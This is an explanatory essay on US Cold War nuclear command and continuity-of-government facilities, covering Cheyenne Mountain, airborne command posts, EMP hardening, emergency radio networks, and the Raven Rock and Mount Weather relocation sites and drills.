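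Sevin writes mainly about missile silos, where the same contest took place on a larger scale. By the 1980s American engineers believed they could build silos 50 to 100 times as hard as the existing ones. Supporters argued that this would force the Soviet Union into costly new technology and leave it unsure of the result. Critics replied that Soviet missiles would eventually become accurate enough to destroy silos of any hardness, and the critics prevailed. The formula supports their argument, since an attacker can cancel a hundredfold increase in hardness by cutting the CEP to a little over a fifth of its previous value. Soviet CEP had fallen by more than that between the R-16 and the R-36M.

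Officials have rarely said clearly whether the mountain could survive a direct hit. In 2018 a reporter asked Rose whether more powerful modern warheads had made it vulnerable. "I don't think we would be open if it was," he said, according to iNFOnews' *Things to know*. But there were other reasons to keep the mountain open, so the fact that it was open does not show that it could survive a direct hit.

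### Warning before the strike

NORAD's main job was to detect an attack and warn the people who would have to respond. Radars, and later satellites, sent their data to the mountain, where the staff compared them, decided whether an attack was under way and told the national leadership and Strategic Air Command. Rose compares the mountain to a brain stem, which gathers signals from the nerves and sends them on to the brain. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about half an hour to reach the mountain. By then the bombers would have had their warning, and the staff would have finished their most important work.

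So the center could be useful without outlasting the war. It had to last only until the first heavy warhead arrived, and it was hard enough to withstand anything smaller before then. A saboteur, a bomber that missed by a couple of miles or a pulse from a high-altitude explosion might have knocked out the old building at Ent. To destroy the center inside the mountain, the Soviet Union would have needed one of its largest missiles, and the launch of that missile would have been part of the attack that NORAD was watching for. The United States needed commanders elsewhere, preferably in mobile command posts, for whatever came after the first half hour.

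The known failures of the warning system came from inside it, so the granite and the springs could not prevent them. In November 1979, for about three minutes, the center's computers treated a test scenario of a missile attack as real data and sent it to other command posts. Laslie says NORAD took about eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way, more than half of the 15 minutes of warning that the early warning radars were supposed to provide. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced another false alarm.

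### Out of the mountain and partly back

After the Cold War, the threat that had justified the bunker seemed remote. In exercises in 2005, NORAD's commander tried to run operations from both the mountain and the headquarters that NORAD shared with U.S. Northern Command at Peterson Air Force Base across town. The split slowed urgent decisions. In July 2006, Admiral Timothy Keating, who led both commands, announced that the main command center would move to Peterson and the mountain would go on "warm standby." He expected to save $150 million to $200 million a year.

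The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, asked for the basis of that figure. GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2007) reported that the commands had no documents to support it. They had identified $41.7 million in one-time costs and $5.5 million in new annual costs. The command, under a new commander, responded that the move was meant to make command more efficient, not to save money. Defense officials also told GAO that they no longer needed a hardened center because the threat of an intercontinental missile strike was low.

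Under the plan, the mountain could become fully functional again in about an hour, given adequate warning. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half that time to reach its target. The center had been ready for a surprise attack because people were always working in it. Now it needed advance notice, as the Greenbrier had.

Congress asked the Pentagon to compare the options properly. Leaving both centers as they were would cost $20 million over ten years, not counting expenses common to every option. Merging them at Peterson while keeping the main computers in the mountain would cost $72 million, and building a full duplicate at Peterson would cost $137 million. The Pentagon chose the merger because it cost least per unit of benefit. But the commands' managers had assigned the benefit scores. For "superior decision making" they gave the existing arrangement 15 percent and the merged center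 100 percent. GAO's second *Defense Infrastructure* report (2008) found that raising the existing arrangement's overall score by just 5 percent would have made it the preferred choice. The new center had opened in May 2008, before these findings appeared, with three waivers from its security requirements.

GAO also concluded that the Pentagon had understated the security problems at Peterson. Critics inside the military told The Washington Times (2008) that the campaign to move had been needlessly quick. The commands called press accounts of the dispute "incomplete and inaccurate," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NORAD, NORTHCOM Cry Foul*. The Washington Times (2010) later reported that, according to a secret Pentagon summary, the basement at Peterson was "not designed to house" NORAD's operations, and its weaknesses included a public road close enough for a truck bomb and a municipal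 airport next door. NORAD said it had dealt with all the vulnerabilities but conceded that it was still working on protection from electromagnetic pulse.

Concern about an electromagnetic pulse brought some of the equipment back. In 2015 the Air Force gave the defense company Raytheon a $700 million contract to support and modernize its attack warning systems, including those in the mountain. Gortney told reporters that the Pentagon was moving to "put capability" into Cheyenne Mountain because it was protected against a pulse. The main command center stayed at Peterson, although some news coverage described the change as NORAD's return. The mountain had become valuable for a kind of protection its designers may not have intended, against a threat that a much smaller nuclear power than the Soviet Union could pose.

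One reason the military gave for leaving Cheyenne Mountain was that North Korea and Iran, then the main threats, had no missiles that could reach Colorado. That judgment did not last long. By 2018, Laslie told Behar that "North Korea has made everything old, new again," and crews from Peterson were returning to the mountain at least once a month to make sure they could operate from there.

Managers at the site often say that replacing it would cost $18 billion. It originally cost $142 million, or about $1 billion in 2018 dollars. The $18 billion figure comes from the organization that looks after the mountain and has an interest in keeping it open, so it is better evidence of how they argue for keeping the site than of what a new one would cost.

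Cheyenne Mountain Space Force Station is still in service in 2026. Space Force lists it as the alternate command center for NORAD and Northern Command and as a place to train and certify crews, while daily operations are at Peterson. Sanchez (2026), in *SBD 1 hosts State of the Base with local civic leaders*, names it among four installations that the local Space Force unit supports. Space Force's *21st Security Forces stand guard over Cheyenne Mountain Complex* calls it a "critical node" and mentions its role in nuclear command communications. Critics quoted in *Does the Cold War Bunker Inside Colorado’s Cheyenne Mountain Have a Modern-Day Military Use?* (2025) question the need for it because crews at Peterson and at Buckley Space Force Base, near Denver, do the same work for less money.

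## Mobile command posts and communications hardened against electromagnetic pulse

By the time Cheyenne Mountain opened in 1966, Strategic Air Command had kept a general in the air around the clock for five years. More accurate missiles endangered a bunker inside a mountain, but they were little use against an aircraft whose position the attacker did not know. The Pentagon also considered making its missiles mobile, and in 1980, Sevin recounts, it published a summary of 30 ways to base them, including on ships, aircraft and dirigibles.

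The first of Strategic Air Command's Looking Glass flights took off on February 3, 1961. The plane was an EC-135, a relative of the Boeing 707 airliner, and its call sign came from the staff's ability to mirror the work of the underground headquarters near Omaha. Boensch (2024), in *The Airborne Command Post System*, explains that with such a plane always airborne, the Soviet Union could not cut off the nuclear forces by concentrating its weapons on a few headquarters and communications centers. In a study for Congress, *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard (1981) counted 13 missile-warning radar sites, 15 command posts for the commanders of nuclear forces, three national command centers and eight large transmitters for reaching submarines and missile crews. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads it could aim at these 39 targets.

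Looking Glass could also launch missiles remotely. By the mid-1960s, Soviet missiles were accurate enough to threaten the underground posts from which crews controlled Minuteman, the main American land-based missile. On April 17, 1967, an airborne crew launched a Minuteman by radio for the first time. The Air Force soon installed the equipment on Looking Glass and on several other EC-135s that waited on the ground in South Dakota and North Dakota. Together the planes could launch any of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles, but only if the underground crews were dead or gave them access. In an emergency, the planes on the ground had runway priority over the bombers.

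Looking Glass's continuous flights ended on July 24, 1990. Crews had flown more than 281,000 hours without an accident, according to U.S. Strategic Command's *E-6B Airborne Command Post (ABNCP)*. That is about 9 percent more than the number of hours in that period, presumably because each relief plane took off before the one it replaced had landed. The planes then flew at irregular intervals and spent the rest of their time on ground alert. In 1998 the Navy's E-6B took over the mission.

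The president's airborne command post spent most of its time on the ground, ready to take off from Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington. The Air Force began replacing the EC-135s there with Boeing 747s in 1974. Four of these 747s, now called E-4Bs, remain in service, and at least one is always on alert, according to the U.S. Air Force's *E-4B*. Trevithick (2026), in *Why The E-4B Nightwatch Always Shadows Air Force One*, describes one waiting in Okinawa in November 2026 while President Trump visited the Philippines and China.

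### How many warheads it takes to hit an airplane

An aircraft in flight is far more fragile than a bunker. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing*, a 1981 report to Congress on where to put a new missile, estimates that an aircraft would fail at an overpressure of 1 to 3 psi. Cheyenne Mountain was rated for 600 psi. At higher altitudes, the heat of the explosion could buckle an aircraft's aluminum skin at distances where the blast would not damage it. For a 1.5-megaton warhead, the report uses a lethal radius of about 8 miles against an aircraft that has just taken off and 6 miles against one cruising at 10,000 to 15,000 feet. These figures are for 747s loaded with missiles, so they should be about right for a 747 carrying a command staff.

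Suppose that such an aircraft has been flying at 450 knots for 15 minutes when the warheads arrive. The attacker knows where it took off but not which way it turned. It has covered 112.5 nautical miles, or 208 kilometers, so it may be anywhere in a circle of about 136,000 square kilometers. A warhead with a lethal radius of 6 miles (9.7 kilometers) covers 293 square kilometers. Dividing one area by the other gives 466 warheads, with a combined yield of about 700 megatons. For a speed $v$, a flight time $t$ and a lethal radius $r$, the number needed is

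$$N = \frac{\pi (vt)^2}{\pi r^2} = \left(\frac{vt}{r}\right)^2$$

| Time in flight at 450 knots | Warheads needed, lethal radius 8 miles | Warheads needed, lethal radius 6 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 29 | 52 |
| 15 minutes | 262 | 466 |
| 30 minutes | 1,048 | 1,862 |

The formula for mobile targets does not include the missile's accuracy, which is the most important factor for fixed targets. A miss of half a mile can save a silo, but it makes almost no difference when the warhead is lethal over six miles. To improve the odds, the attacker has to send more megatons.

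These figures are approximate. Lethal circles must overlap to leave no gaps, which adds about a fifth to the total. But a real aircraft takes time to reach full speed, which lowers the total, and an attacker willing to accept an even chance of success could send half as many warheads.

An alert aircraft would have only minutes to escape an attack, since missiles from a submarine near the coast could reach an inland airfield within 15 minutes of launch. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that the aircraft might start its takeoff run two or three minutes after the first missile broke the surface, but called this perhaps optimistic. The crew might have to sit in the cockpit at all times and leave on the first warning, without waiting for confirmation. In a crisis, the Soviet Union might mistake a takeoff prompted by a false alarm for preparations to attack.

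Looking Glass avoided the problem because it was already in the air. If an attacker had to barrage the entire north-central United States to be sure of hitting it, covering that area of about a million square miles would have taken some 8,000 megatons.

All these numbers depend on the attacker being unable to see the aircraft. If it could track the aircraft and correct a missile's course in flight, a single warhead might be enough to destroy it. In 1981 that looked impractical. A jet can travel about 200 miles during a missile's half-hour flight, and a warhead able to correct for that would have needed a receiver and an engine that took up at least half of the missile's payload. The Office of Technology Assessment considered tracking by radars in Cuba and heat sensors in orbit, and thought the United States could jam or evade them. The easiest method was probably to follow the aircraft's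 own radio signals. Command posts are especially vulnerable to this because they have to transmit to be of any use, whereas a plane carrying missiles could keep silent for most of a flight.

The president also had to reach the airplane. A 1962 Pentagon study described in Time found that a 100-megaton bomb would destroy a helicopter in flight anywhere within 50 miles of the White House, and Andrews is about ten miles away. The Air Force later based the 747s at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, where their crews had more warning of an attack but were a thousand miles from the president.

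### Fuel, crews and somewhere to land

Staying in the air was expensive. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that a large turboprop would burn 4,000 gallons of fuel an hour at $1.17 a gallon. On those assumptions, keeping one aloft continuously would have cost about $41 million a year in fuel alone. Other nuclear commanders also had airborne posts, but Hamre and colleagues report that, to save money, those planes did not fly continuously. The Air Force wanted at least six E-4s so that one could always be flying as Looking Glass while another waited for the president, but it got four. In June 2017 a tornado at Offutt damaged two of them, and for weeks only one was available.

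Aircraft also limited the size of the staff. An EC-135 carried about 20 people and the early E-4 was to carry 45, while the Greenbrier had bunks for more than a thousand. According to Strategic Command's description of the later Looking Glass staff, the officer who led the missile launch team was also the intelligence planner, and one sergeant kept count of every strategic weapon in the American inventory. Logistics planners looked for surviving bases where returning bombers could refuel and their crews could eat and sleep. A staff this small could pass on orders and keep track of the remaining forces, but it could not govern a country.

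In peacetime, Looking Glass crews worked shifts of about eight hours before another crew took over, but after an attack there might have been no relief crew. Fuel set a firmer limit. The E-4B can fly for 12 hours on its own fuel and 72 hours with refueling in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-4 National Airborne Operations Center*. The tankers need runways too. Several hundred American airfields could take large jets, but Soviet missiles could have destroyed all of them in the first half hour. The Office of Technology Assessment looked at building 4,600 simple airstrips so that some would survive. Spaced 25 miles apart, they would have covered the continental United States and cost $30 billion to $40 billion. Ground bursts would also have thrown up huge amounts of dust. Ash from Mount St. Helens had damaged several aircraft in flight in 1980, and nobody was sure how the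 dust of a nuclear war would affect jet engines.

A ship could stay out for weeks and carry a much larger staff. The Navy began USS Northampton as a heavy cruiser during the Second World War and finished it in 1953 as a command ship. In the 1960s Northampton and a converted aircraft carrier, USS Wright, took turns as a floating emergency command post off the Atlantic coast. Helicopter crews who trained to collect the president from the White House lawn could have flown him to the ship on duty instead of to one of the mountain bunkers.

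At 30 knots, a command ship could travel only 7.5 nautical miles in 15 minutes, so a few large warheads would be enough to destroy it if the attacker knew its position at launch. If the last sighting was a day old, the ship could be up to 720 nautical miles away, and a barrage would have to cover a large part of the western Atlantic. The ship's safety therefore depended on not being followed, and Soviet trawlers often followed American warships. The Navy retired both ships in 1970. Planners had also briefly considered turning a Polaris missile submarine into an undersea command post for the president. It would have been much harder to find, but it would have had to come near the surface to send most messages, and sending them could have revealed its position.

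By 1981 the government was considering putting command posts in trucks. Hamre and colleagues describe a plan in which some vans would always be moving at random and in secret, and more would join them in a crisis. The vans would work alongside the aircraft at first and take over as the aircraft had to land. The plan also included mobile radios and a means of launching replacement satellites. It would have added $1.8 billion over ten years to the $13.9 billion cost of continuing with the existing system.

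The government put some of its command equipment on trucks. The Air Force fielded mobile ground stations for its missile-warning satellites. The journalist James Mann has described secret exercises under President Reagan in which convoys of lead-lined trucks, bought by a classified continuity program, carried communications equipment to the places where teams of officials were to set up a government.

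A truck driving at 50 miles an hour gets 12.5 miles away in 15 minutes. Five warheads with the 8-mile radius used for aircraft would cover everywhere it could have gone, though the attacker might need a few more because a truck is sturdier than an airplane. So the convoys depended on secrecy, as the Greenbrier did, but a leak would have harmed them less because a convoy could move. A convoy still needed diesel, passable roads and bridges, and people nearby who would keep its location secret.

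Aircraft are still the government's main mobile command posts. In April 2024 the Air Force gave Sierra Nevada Corporation a $13 billion contract to replace the E-4B with the E-4C, a converted 747-8. The first E-4C flew in August 2025. Deliveries are due to run through 2036, although the E-4Bs can serve only until about 2033. According to Aviation Week's *USAF Planning For Up To Eight E-4C ‘Doomsday’ Aircraft*, the Air Force is considering as many as eight, which would double the fleet.

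### How a bomb in space damages equipment on the ground

Gamma rays from a nuclear explosion far above the atmosphere travel down until they meet denser air. Most stop between about 20 and 40 kilometers up, where they knock electrons out of air molecules. The electrons fly off at close to the speed of light, and Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, which makes them give off radio waves. Because the electrons all start moving at nearly the same moment, their waves add up to one sharp pulse, which peaks within a few billionths of a second and can reach tens of thousands of volts per meter at the ground.

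The pulse can reach any place from which the explosion is above the horizon. For a burst at height $h$ above an Earth of radius $R$, the distance along the ground is

$$d = R \arccos\left(\frac{R}{R+h}\right)$$

At 400 kilometers up, $d$ is about 2,200 kilometers, so one explosion over the middle of the United States would affect nearly all of the mainland.

A much slower pulse follows, lasting from seconds to minutes, as the expanding debris distorts Earth's magnetic field. It is too weak to damage a radio directly, but it can drive enough current through power lines hundreds of kilometers long to overheat the large transformers at the ends.

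On the night of July 8, 1962, Hawaiian time, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometers above the Pacific near Johnston Island, in a test called Starfish Prime. The electromagnetic pulse was much stronger than physicists had predicted and drove some of their instruments off the scale. In Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away, some 300 streetlights went out, burglar alarms rang, and a telephone company's microwave link failed. The explosion also filled the space around Earth with fast electrons, which disabled several satellites over the following months.

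The streetlights that failed were a small share of those on Oahu, though people often cite them as proof of what a pulse can do. Charles Vittitoe, a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories, studied one of the failed circuits in 1989 and concluded that the pulse caused the failure. The circuit lay at an angle that let voltage build up as the pulse traveled along the wire. Long lines at such an angle were therefore at risk, but most electrical equipment in Hawaii kept working.

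The field in Hawaii was well below the strength a pulse can reach, and little of the equipment there contained transistors. That October a Soviet test of 300 kilotons over Kazakhstan, a fifth of Starfish Prime's yield, blew the fuses along a 570-kilometer telephone line. Modern digital circuits run on very low voltages, so a smaller surge can upset or destroy them. Hamre and colleagues found in 1981 that technical experts still disagreed about how widespread the damage would be, and that engineers had hardened only a small fraction of the command system, mostly its newer parts. Of the president's four 747s, only the newest had protection against the pulse, and the Air Force did not finish converting the others until 1985.

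### Keeping the pulse out

Engineers protect equipment from an electromagnetic pulse by enclosing it on all six sides in welded steel or copper, so that the pulse drives currents through the metal instead of through the circuits inside. Every opening weakens this shield, so doors need rows of metal spring fingers that press against the frame, and vents need a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes that let air through but block the longer radio waves of the pulse. The American military standard for important ground facilities requires at least 80 decibels of shielding over much of the frequency range. Shielding of 80 decibels cuts the field to one ten-thousandth, so 50,000 volts per meter outside would fall to 5 inside.

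The cables are usually a bigger danger than the field itself, because a power or telephone line acts as an antenna and carries the surge through the wall. Engineers bring the cables in together at one metal panel and protect each with a surge arrester followed by a filter. The arrester does nothing at normal voltage, but when the voltage jumps, it conducts and diverts most of the current into the outside of the box and the ground. The filter blocks the rest of the surge, letting through only the frequencies the equipment needs.

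Optical fiber avoids much of this trouble because glass does not conduct electricity. The fiber can enter through a narrow metal tube with no arrester or filter if the cable has no metal reinforcement. The amplifiers and switches along a long-distance route still need their own power and shielding.

Aircraft designers can use the metal skin as part of the box, but they have to deal with windows, doors and dozens of antennas.

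Shielding also deteriorates. Door contacts corrode, arresters wear out, and technicians eventually drill holes for new cables, so maintenance crews have to repeat the tests for as long as the site is in use. They place a transmitter outside and a receiver inside to find leaks, and inject surges into the cables to see how much gets through. To test bombers and other large planes, the Air Force built a huge platform in New Mexico, where it parked them and exposed them to simulated pulses. It built the platform from wood because a metal structure would have distorted the pulse. Even a shield that passes its tests may not prevent all damage, so a careful operator keeps spare circuit boards in a shielded store and has staff who know how to fit them.

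### Radio after the telephone network fails

A command post that survived would still have needed a way to send orders. The military leased many of its lines from the public telephone network, which was not built to withstand a nuclear attack. Ordinary long-distance radio bounces signals off the ionosphere, a layer of charged air high in the atmosphere. Nuclear explosions could disturb that layer enough to black out the signals for hours.

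Very low frequency radio is much more reliable. Its waves are 10 to 100 kilometers long, follow the curve of the Earth, and reach a little way into the sea. A 20-kilohertz signal loses 63 percent of its strength with every 1.8 meters of seawater, while a 20-megahertz signal loses that much every 6 centimeters. A submarine can therefore receive very low frequency messages while submerged, though only slowly and as short texts.

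Such long waves need a very long antenna. A good length for a simple wire is a quarter of a wavelength, which is 3.75 kilometers at 20 kilohertz. *Here's How The E-4B Nightwatch Talks To Submarines* (Cenciotti, 2026) describes the 15,000-foot wire, about 4.6 kilometers long, that the E-4B stores in its tail. To transmit to submarines, the Navy's planes reel out a wire of similar or greater length and fly in tight circles so that it hangs almost straight down. The wire also picks up the pulse very well, so it needs heavy surge protection where it enters the aircraft.

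The Navy kept one of these relay planes continuously airborne over the Atlantic. The first airframe for their next replacement, the E-130J, arrived in October 2026 (Newdick, 2026, *First C-130J For Navy's New E-130J Phoenix II Ballistic Submarine Communications Fleet*). The Navy plans to field 31 of them, about twice its current fleet, according to Aviation Week's *New Report Details E-130J Tacamo Fleet Size, Costs*.

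On land, the Air Force began building the Ground Wave Emergency Network in the 1980s to carry warnings and orders to its bases after a pulse had disabled the telephones. Unstaffed relay stations, each with a tower about 300 feet high, would send short digital messages at 150 to 175 kilohertz. At those frequencies the waves travel along the ground and do not need the ionosphere. The stations would be 150 to 200 miles apart, and if one stopped working, the others would route messages around it. A nearby explosion would have knocked down any of the towers, so the network needed many of them to survive, and early plans called for about 240.

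Many of the communities chosen for a tower did not want one. Opponents feared that a tower would make them a target, worried about the health effects of the radio waves, and objected to preparing for a long nuclear war. In Oregon, the No GWEN Alliance of Lane County sued the Air Force for leaving the effects of nuclear war out of its environmental assessment. A federal appeals court ruled against the group in 1988, finding the connection between building a radio tower and a nuclear war too remote. The Air Force needed the cooperation of dozens of places for this network and could not hide the towers, whereas the Greenbrier bunker had required the cooperation of only one hotel and one town.

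By 1994 Congress had stopped funding new towers, and fewer than 60 were standing. Satellite terminals replaced the network within a few years, and the Coast Guard reused many of the sites to broadcast corrections for satellite navigation.

### False messages

None of this equipment could keep out a false message. The filter on a cable has to pass the signals that the people inside want to receive, so it will also pass a forged one. Optical fiber does not conduct the pulse, but it carries hostile software like any other data.

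Planners guarded against forged orders. An order to use nuclear weapons had to arrive in an exact format with the right codes, which conveyed the commander's authority and let the receiving officer verify it. According to Hamre and colleagues, the forces were prepared to execute any message that met the specifications. The codes would have stopped an outsider who lacked them but not someone who had stolen them. They also could not show whether the president had been given true information. In NORAD's false alarm of 1979, the test scenario reached other command posts over the proper circuits. If a president had believed it and ordered retaliation, the codes would have confirmed the order as genuine.

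The Pentagon guarded against bad warning data mainly by requiring two different systems to report an attack, normally satellites that detected the heat of the launch and then radars that tracked the missiles. A fault in one was unlikely to appear in the other at the same time. Someone falsifying the data would have had to corrupt both systems, or the computers that combined their data.

A command post could not be isolated from intrusion without cutting the outside connections it needed to do its job. Cold War command posts had some protection because much of their equipment contained little software and crews checked important codes against paper. Newer systems have less of this accidental isolation. The E-4B now carries commercial electronics, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Navy told the GAO that it would improve the E-130J through software changes, TWZ reports, so the aircraft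 will keep receiving new code for as long as it flies.

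## Raven Rock and Mount Weather, from the first drills to September 11, 2001

An airborne command post had room for a few dozen people, enough to pass on orders, but running what was left of the country would have taken thousands. From the early 1950s, the government prepared places for them at relocation sites in an arc around Washington. The two main sites were built inside mountains. Raven Rock, in Pennsylvania just over the Maryland border, was for the military, and Mount Weather, in Virginia, was for the president and the civilian agencies. Their great weakness was that most of the people with places inside worked in Washington, and once the Soviet Union had missiles, a warhead could reach the capital before they could escape.

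### Inside the mountains

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, proposed a command post outside Washington after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Atomic Skies (2012), a blog on nuclear history, describes the war that planners then expected as about a month of atomic bombing followed by years of ground fighting. Bombs were so scarce that only cities and industrial centers seemed worth one. A headquarters in the hills therefore seemed fairly safe, but within a decade or so both sides had enough bombs to spare some for such targets.

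Raven Rock has 265,000 square feet of floor space, according to Time, more than twice as much as the Greenbrier. Garrett Graff, a journalist who wrote a book about the site, says in The War Zone's *Raven Rock Author Tells Us How Our Government Plans For Its Own* that it could hold about 5,000 people. That is 53 square feet per person for working, sleeping and everything else, roughly half of what the Greenbrier offered. *Washington's secret Doomsday plans*, an extract from Graff's book in The Week, describes three-story office buildings inside the caverns of both mountains, with police and fire departments, for people who might live underground for a month at a time.

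Mount Weather, at 200,000 square feet, is somewhat smaller. The Bureau of Mines had tested the rock there by setting off up to 34 pounds of dynamite at once, and crews later drove 21,000 iron bolts into the roofs of the tunnels and rooms. Gilbert Fowler, a foreman there, estimated for Time that the solid steel entrance door was 5 feet thick, 10 feet high and nearly 20 feet across. A slab of that size would weigh about 245 tons, ten times as much as a blast door at Cheyenne Mountain, so either the door is partly hollow or Fowler overestimated its size. Two tanks above ground held 250,000 gallons of water, enough for 200 people for more than a month. At the same rate, 2,000 people would have emptied them in three or four days and then depended on reservoirs cut into the rock.

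A roster determined who could enter. Officials had to show a special identity card at the gate, and anyone who arrived after an attack would have passed radiation sensors. The staff would have sent the most contaminated people to the showers, burned their clothes and given them military coveralls. J. Leo Bourassa, who ran the site until the late 1960s, told Time that he would have had guards shoot anyone not on the roster who tried to get in, including officials' relatives. He had also told his staff to throw out troublemakers, no matter how high the radiation was outside.

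Bourassa's successor, Bernard Gallagher, wrote the rules for the medical teams. They were to value all lives equally, except those of the president and the president's successor. Patients whose treatment would cost other lives would get a blue toe tag and no extraordinary care. Only the president, Cabinet secretaries and Supreme Court justices had private rooms. The mountain could hold several thousand people but had bunks for only a third to a half of them. It also had sedatives and a padded cell for anyone who could not cope.

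Most of the other sites in the arc were much less protected. In December 1959 there were 58 emergency headquarters within 300 miles of Washington, according to a National Security Council paper, the Office of the Historian's *Briefing Note for the December 16 NSC Meeting*. The government had picked 17 of them to operate for the first 30 days after an attack. Only Raven Rock, Mount Weather and the Atomic Energy Commission's site had adequate protection from fallout, and improving the other 14 would cost an estimated $12 million. The State Department was to move to a cattle research farm, and its officials had not yet agreed with other agencies on whether the farm needed blast protection.

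The Federal Reserve later built a 140,000-square-foot bunker at Culpeper, Virginia. The staff had a 30-day menu of freeze-dried food and a cold tunnel for bodies they could not yet bury. Well into the 1980s, the vault held a nine-foot-high wall of shrink-wrapped banknotes, with a forklift to move the pallets, so that the government could restart the economy with cash. In July 1992 the bunker's administrators learned that the government no longer needed it for this purpose.

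The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) took over Mount Weather when the agency was founded in 1979, and its planners soon doubted that the arc of relocation sites would survive. John Policastro, who headed FEMA's continuity division, said in *Mushroom* (Zuckerman, 1981) that it would be prudent to assume the Soviet Union had found the sites and targeted them. An enemy, he said, "can dig out anything they want now." He would have kept Mount Weather anyway, since the government had already paid for it and it was cheap to run.

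### Leaving Washington with three hours' notice

The first full rehearsal, an exercise called Operation Alert, took place on June 15, 1955. Imaginary bombs hit 61 cities in the United States and its territories, and 15,000 federal workers left Washington for other sites. A newspaper article, *Mock Atomic Attack To Test U.S. Cities* (1955), put those sites 30 to 300 miles away. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Civil Defense, 1955*, which draws on press reports, President Eisenhower left the White House just after noon, more than three hours before the bomb was due, and signed a proclamation of emergency in a Cadillac doing 70 miles an hour. Children shouted "Hey, Ike" along the route, even though it was secret.

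Secretary of State John Foster Dulles stayed at his desk through the simulated explosion and then left for New York. Congress, which had no relocation site yet, carried on as usual. A deputy director of Washington's civil defense called the exercise a show, refused to take part and lost his job. The planners also made the exercise easy for the staff. Under the CIA's *IAC Plan for Operation Alert 1955* (1955), people doing their daily work at the relocation sites were to assume that no attack had happened and that Washington was intact.

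The exercise showed that thousands of people could drive out of an undamaged city on a scheduled day, but Eisenhower did not think it showed much more. When a Cabinet secretary said in 1956 that 450 people had left "rather smoothly" in a drill, Eisenhower replied that in a real attack they would be scared, hysterical and "absolutely nuts," according to a White House memo quoted by Time. During another drill, a truck loaded with pigs blocked the narrow road up to the site, and the president's convoy had to wait while the driver backed the truck up the mountain.

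The National Security Council, the president's senior advisers on war and foreign policy, took little part in these drills. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 429th NSC Meeting* records that members heard in December 1959 that they had not met during Operation Alert for two years. The following May, aides telephoned them without warning and had them flown to Mount Weather, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting*. There, Bourassa says, he handed Eisenhower the report that the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

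### Moving the president

From the mid-1950s, an Air Force helicopter squadron at Olmsted Air Force Base in Pennsylvania, posing as an ordinary rescue unit, stood ready to collect the president. Its crews practiced with dark visors to protect their eyes from the nuclear flash and wore rubber suits impregnated with lead. If they arrived after the bomb fell, they were to cut into the White House bunker with crowbars and acetylene torches, and a second unit would bring cranes. The base was about 90 miles from the White House, more than half an hour's flight. That distance kept the helicopters safe from a bomb on Washington, but they could collect the president before a missile struck only if they took off before it was launched.

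Eisenhower's naval aide, Edward Beach, expected a hydrogen bomb to leave a deep lake where Washington had been, probably drowning anyone who survived in a shelter there. Beach had the government dock a refurbished wartime PT boat, a small, fast torpedo boat, at the Washington Navy Yard. An armored limousine would have brought the president to the Potomac, the boat would have carried him downstream, and Secret Service agents waiting there would have driven him to a bunker. Radar gave 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, and at 40 knots the boat would have covered under 12 miles in that time, so the plan made more sense against bombers.

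A helicopter takes about 20 minutes to fly the 48 miles from the White House to Mount Weather, and a missile from a submarine off the coast could arrive in 10 to 15. The 1962 Pentagon study that put the danger zone for helicopters at 50 miles assumed a 100-megaton bomb, which would have endangered the passengers for the whole flight. But the Soviet Union never fielded a missile with so large a warhead. The danger radius grows with the cube root of a bomb's yield, so a one-megaton explosion would bring down a helicopter only within about 11 miles, less than five minutes' flying. A president already aboard when the warning came would have had a fair chance of escaping.

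The study also examined where the dozen officials in the line of succession spent their days and nights, and this finding was more damaging. All of them were often well within the killing range of an attack on the capital. Congress had lengthened the line in 1947, but extra successors help only if they are in different places. If each of the twelve were in Washington four days out of five, independently of the others, all twelve would be there on about 7 percent of days ($0.8^{12} \approx 0.07$). Real schedules are far from independent, because the same crisis or ceremony brings everyone to town at once.

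FEMA later designed a system to track each successor, which in a crisis could follow them even as they walked down a hall. When President Reagan addressed Congress in February 1981 and every successor planned to attend, the White House ordered Secretary of Education Terrel Bell, the last in line, to stay away. This precaution required almost no resources and no advance warning.

Even a president who escaped an attack might have been unable to direct the war. Burr (2012), introducing a declassified Pentagon history of nuclear command, cites a report which found that a president under attack could try to escape or try to command the forces, but not both.

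### Whether the staff would come

Most agencies made no provision for families. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official during the Cuban missile crisis, told Time that he never took the plan seriously because it required people to "run for the hills, leaving our families behind." Mount Weather's managers also worried that their own workers might not leave their families.

On November 9, 1965, a power failure darkened much of the Northeast. Bourassa feared that a precise nuclear strike had caused it, so he ordered Mount Weather's staff to report and sent buses to collect the 200-plus employees who lived in the area. More than 80 percent reported, according to Time, which calls this the only full alert in the site's history up to 1992.

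The 80 percent turnout was better than the managers had expected, and it shows that a sudden recall could bring in most of a local workforce even though their families had no place inside. It is much weaker evidence of how many would come in a nuclear war. The blackout was hundreds of miles away and nobody had seen a bomb go off, so leaving home that evening did not mean leaving a family to die. The 80 percent would also include anyone who took two hours to arrive, which would have been too late in a missile attack. The result covers only people who lived near the mountain, not the officials in Washington for whom the bunker was built. Up to 40 people stayed away, and the effect of their absence would depend on their jobs, since a bunker can manage without a fifth of its clerks more easily than without the only mechanic who understands the generators.

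In 1978, the General Accounting Office (GAO) questioned 534 members of emergency teams in six departments, Zuckerman reports. More than 80 percent said they would probably report for duty, but 76 percent said that better arrangements for their families would make them more likely to come, and fewer than half felt prepared to do their emergency jobs. One high-ranking official assigned to Mount Weather put the chances of going at 50 percent and planned to bring the family along, asking, "What are the guards going to do?" Under Bourassa's order, the guards might have shot them.

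The Federal Reserve tried to remove the problem by letting staff bring their families to its relocation sites, and the Treasury tried to do so by arranging lodgings for families in an area it considered low-risk. Departments also formed three teams each, one to stay in Washington, one for Mount Weather and one for the agency's own site, so that a function could survive if one team arrived late or was killed. Having three teams helped less than it appears to, because the members of all three lived near Washington and had the same reasons to stay there.

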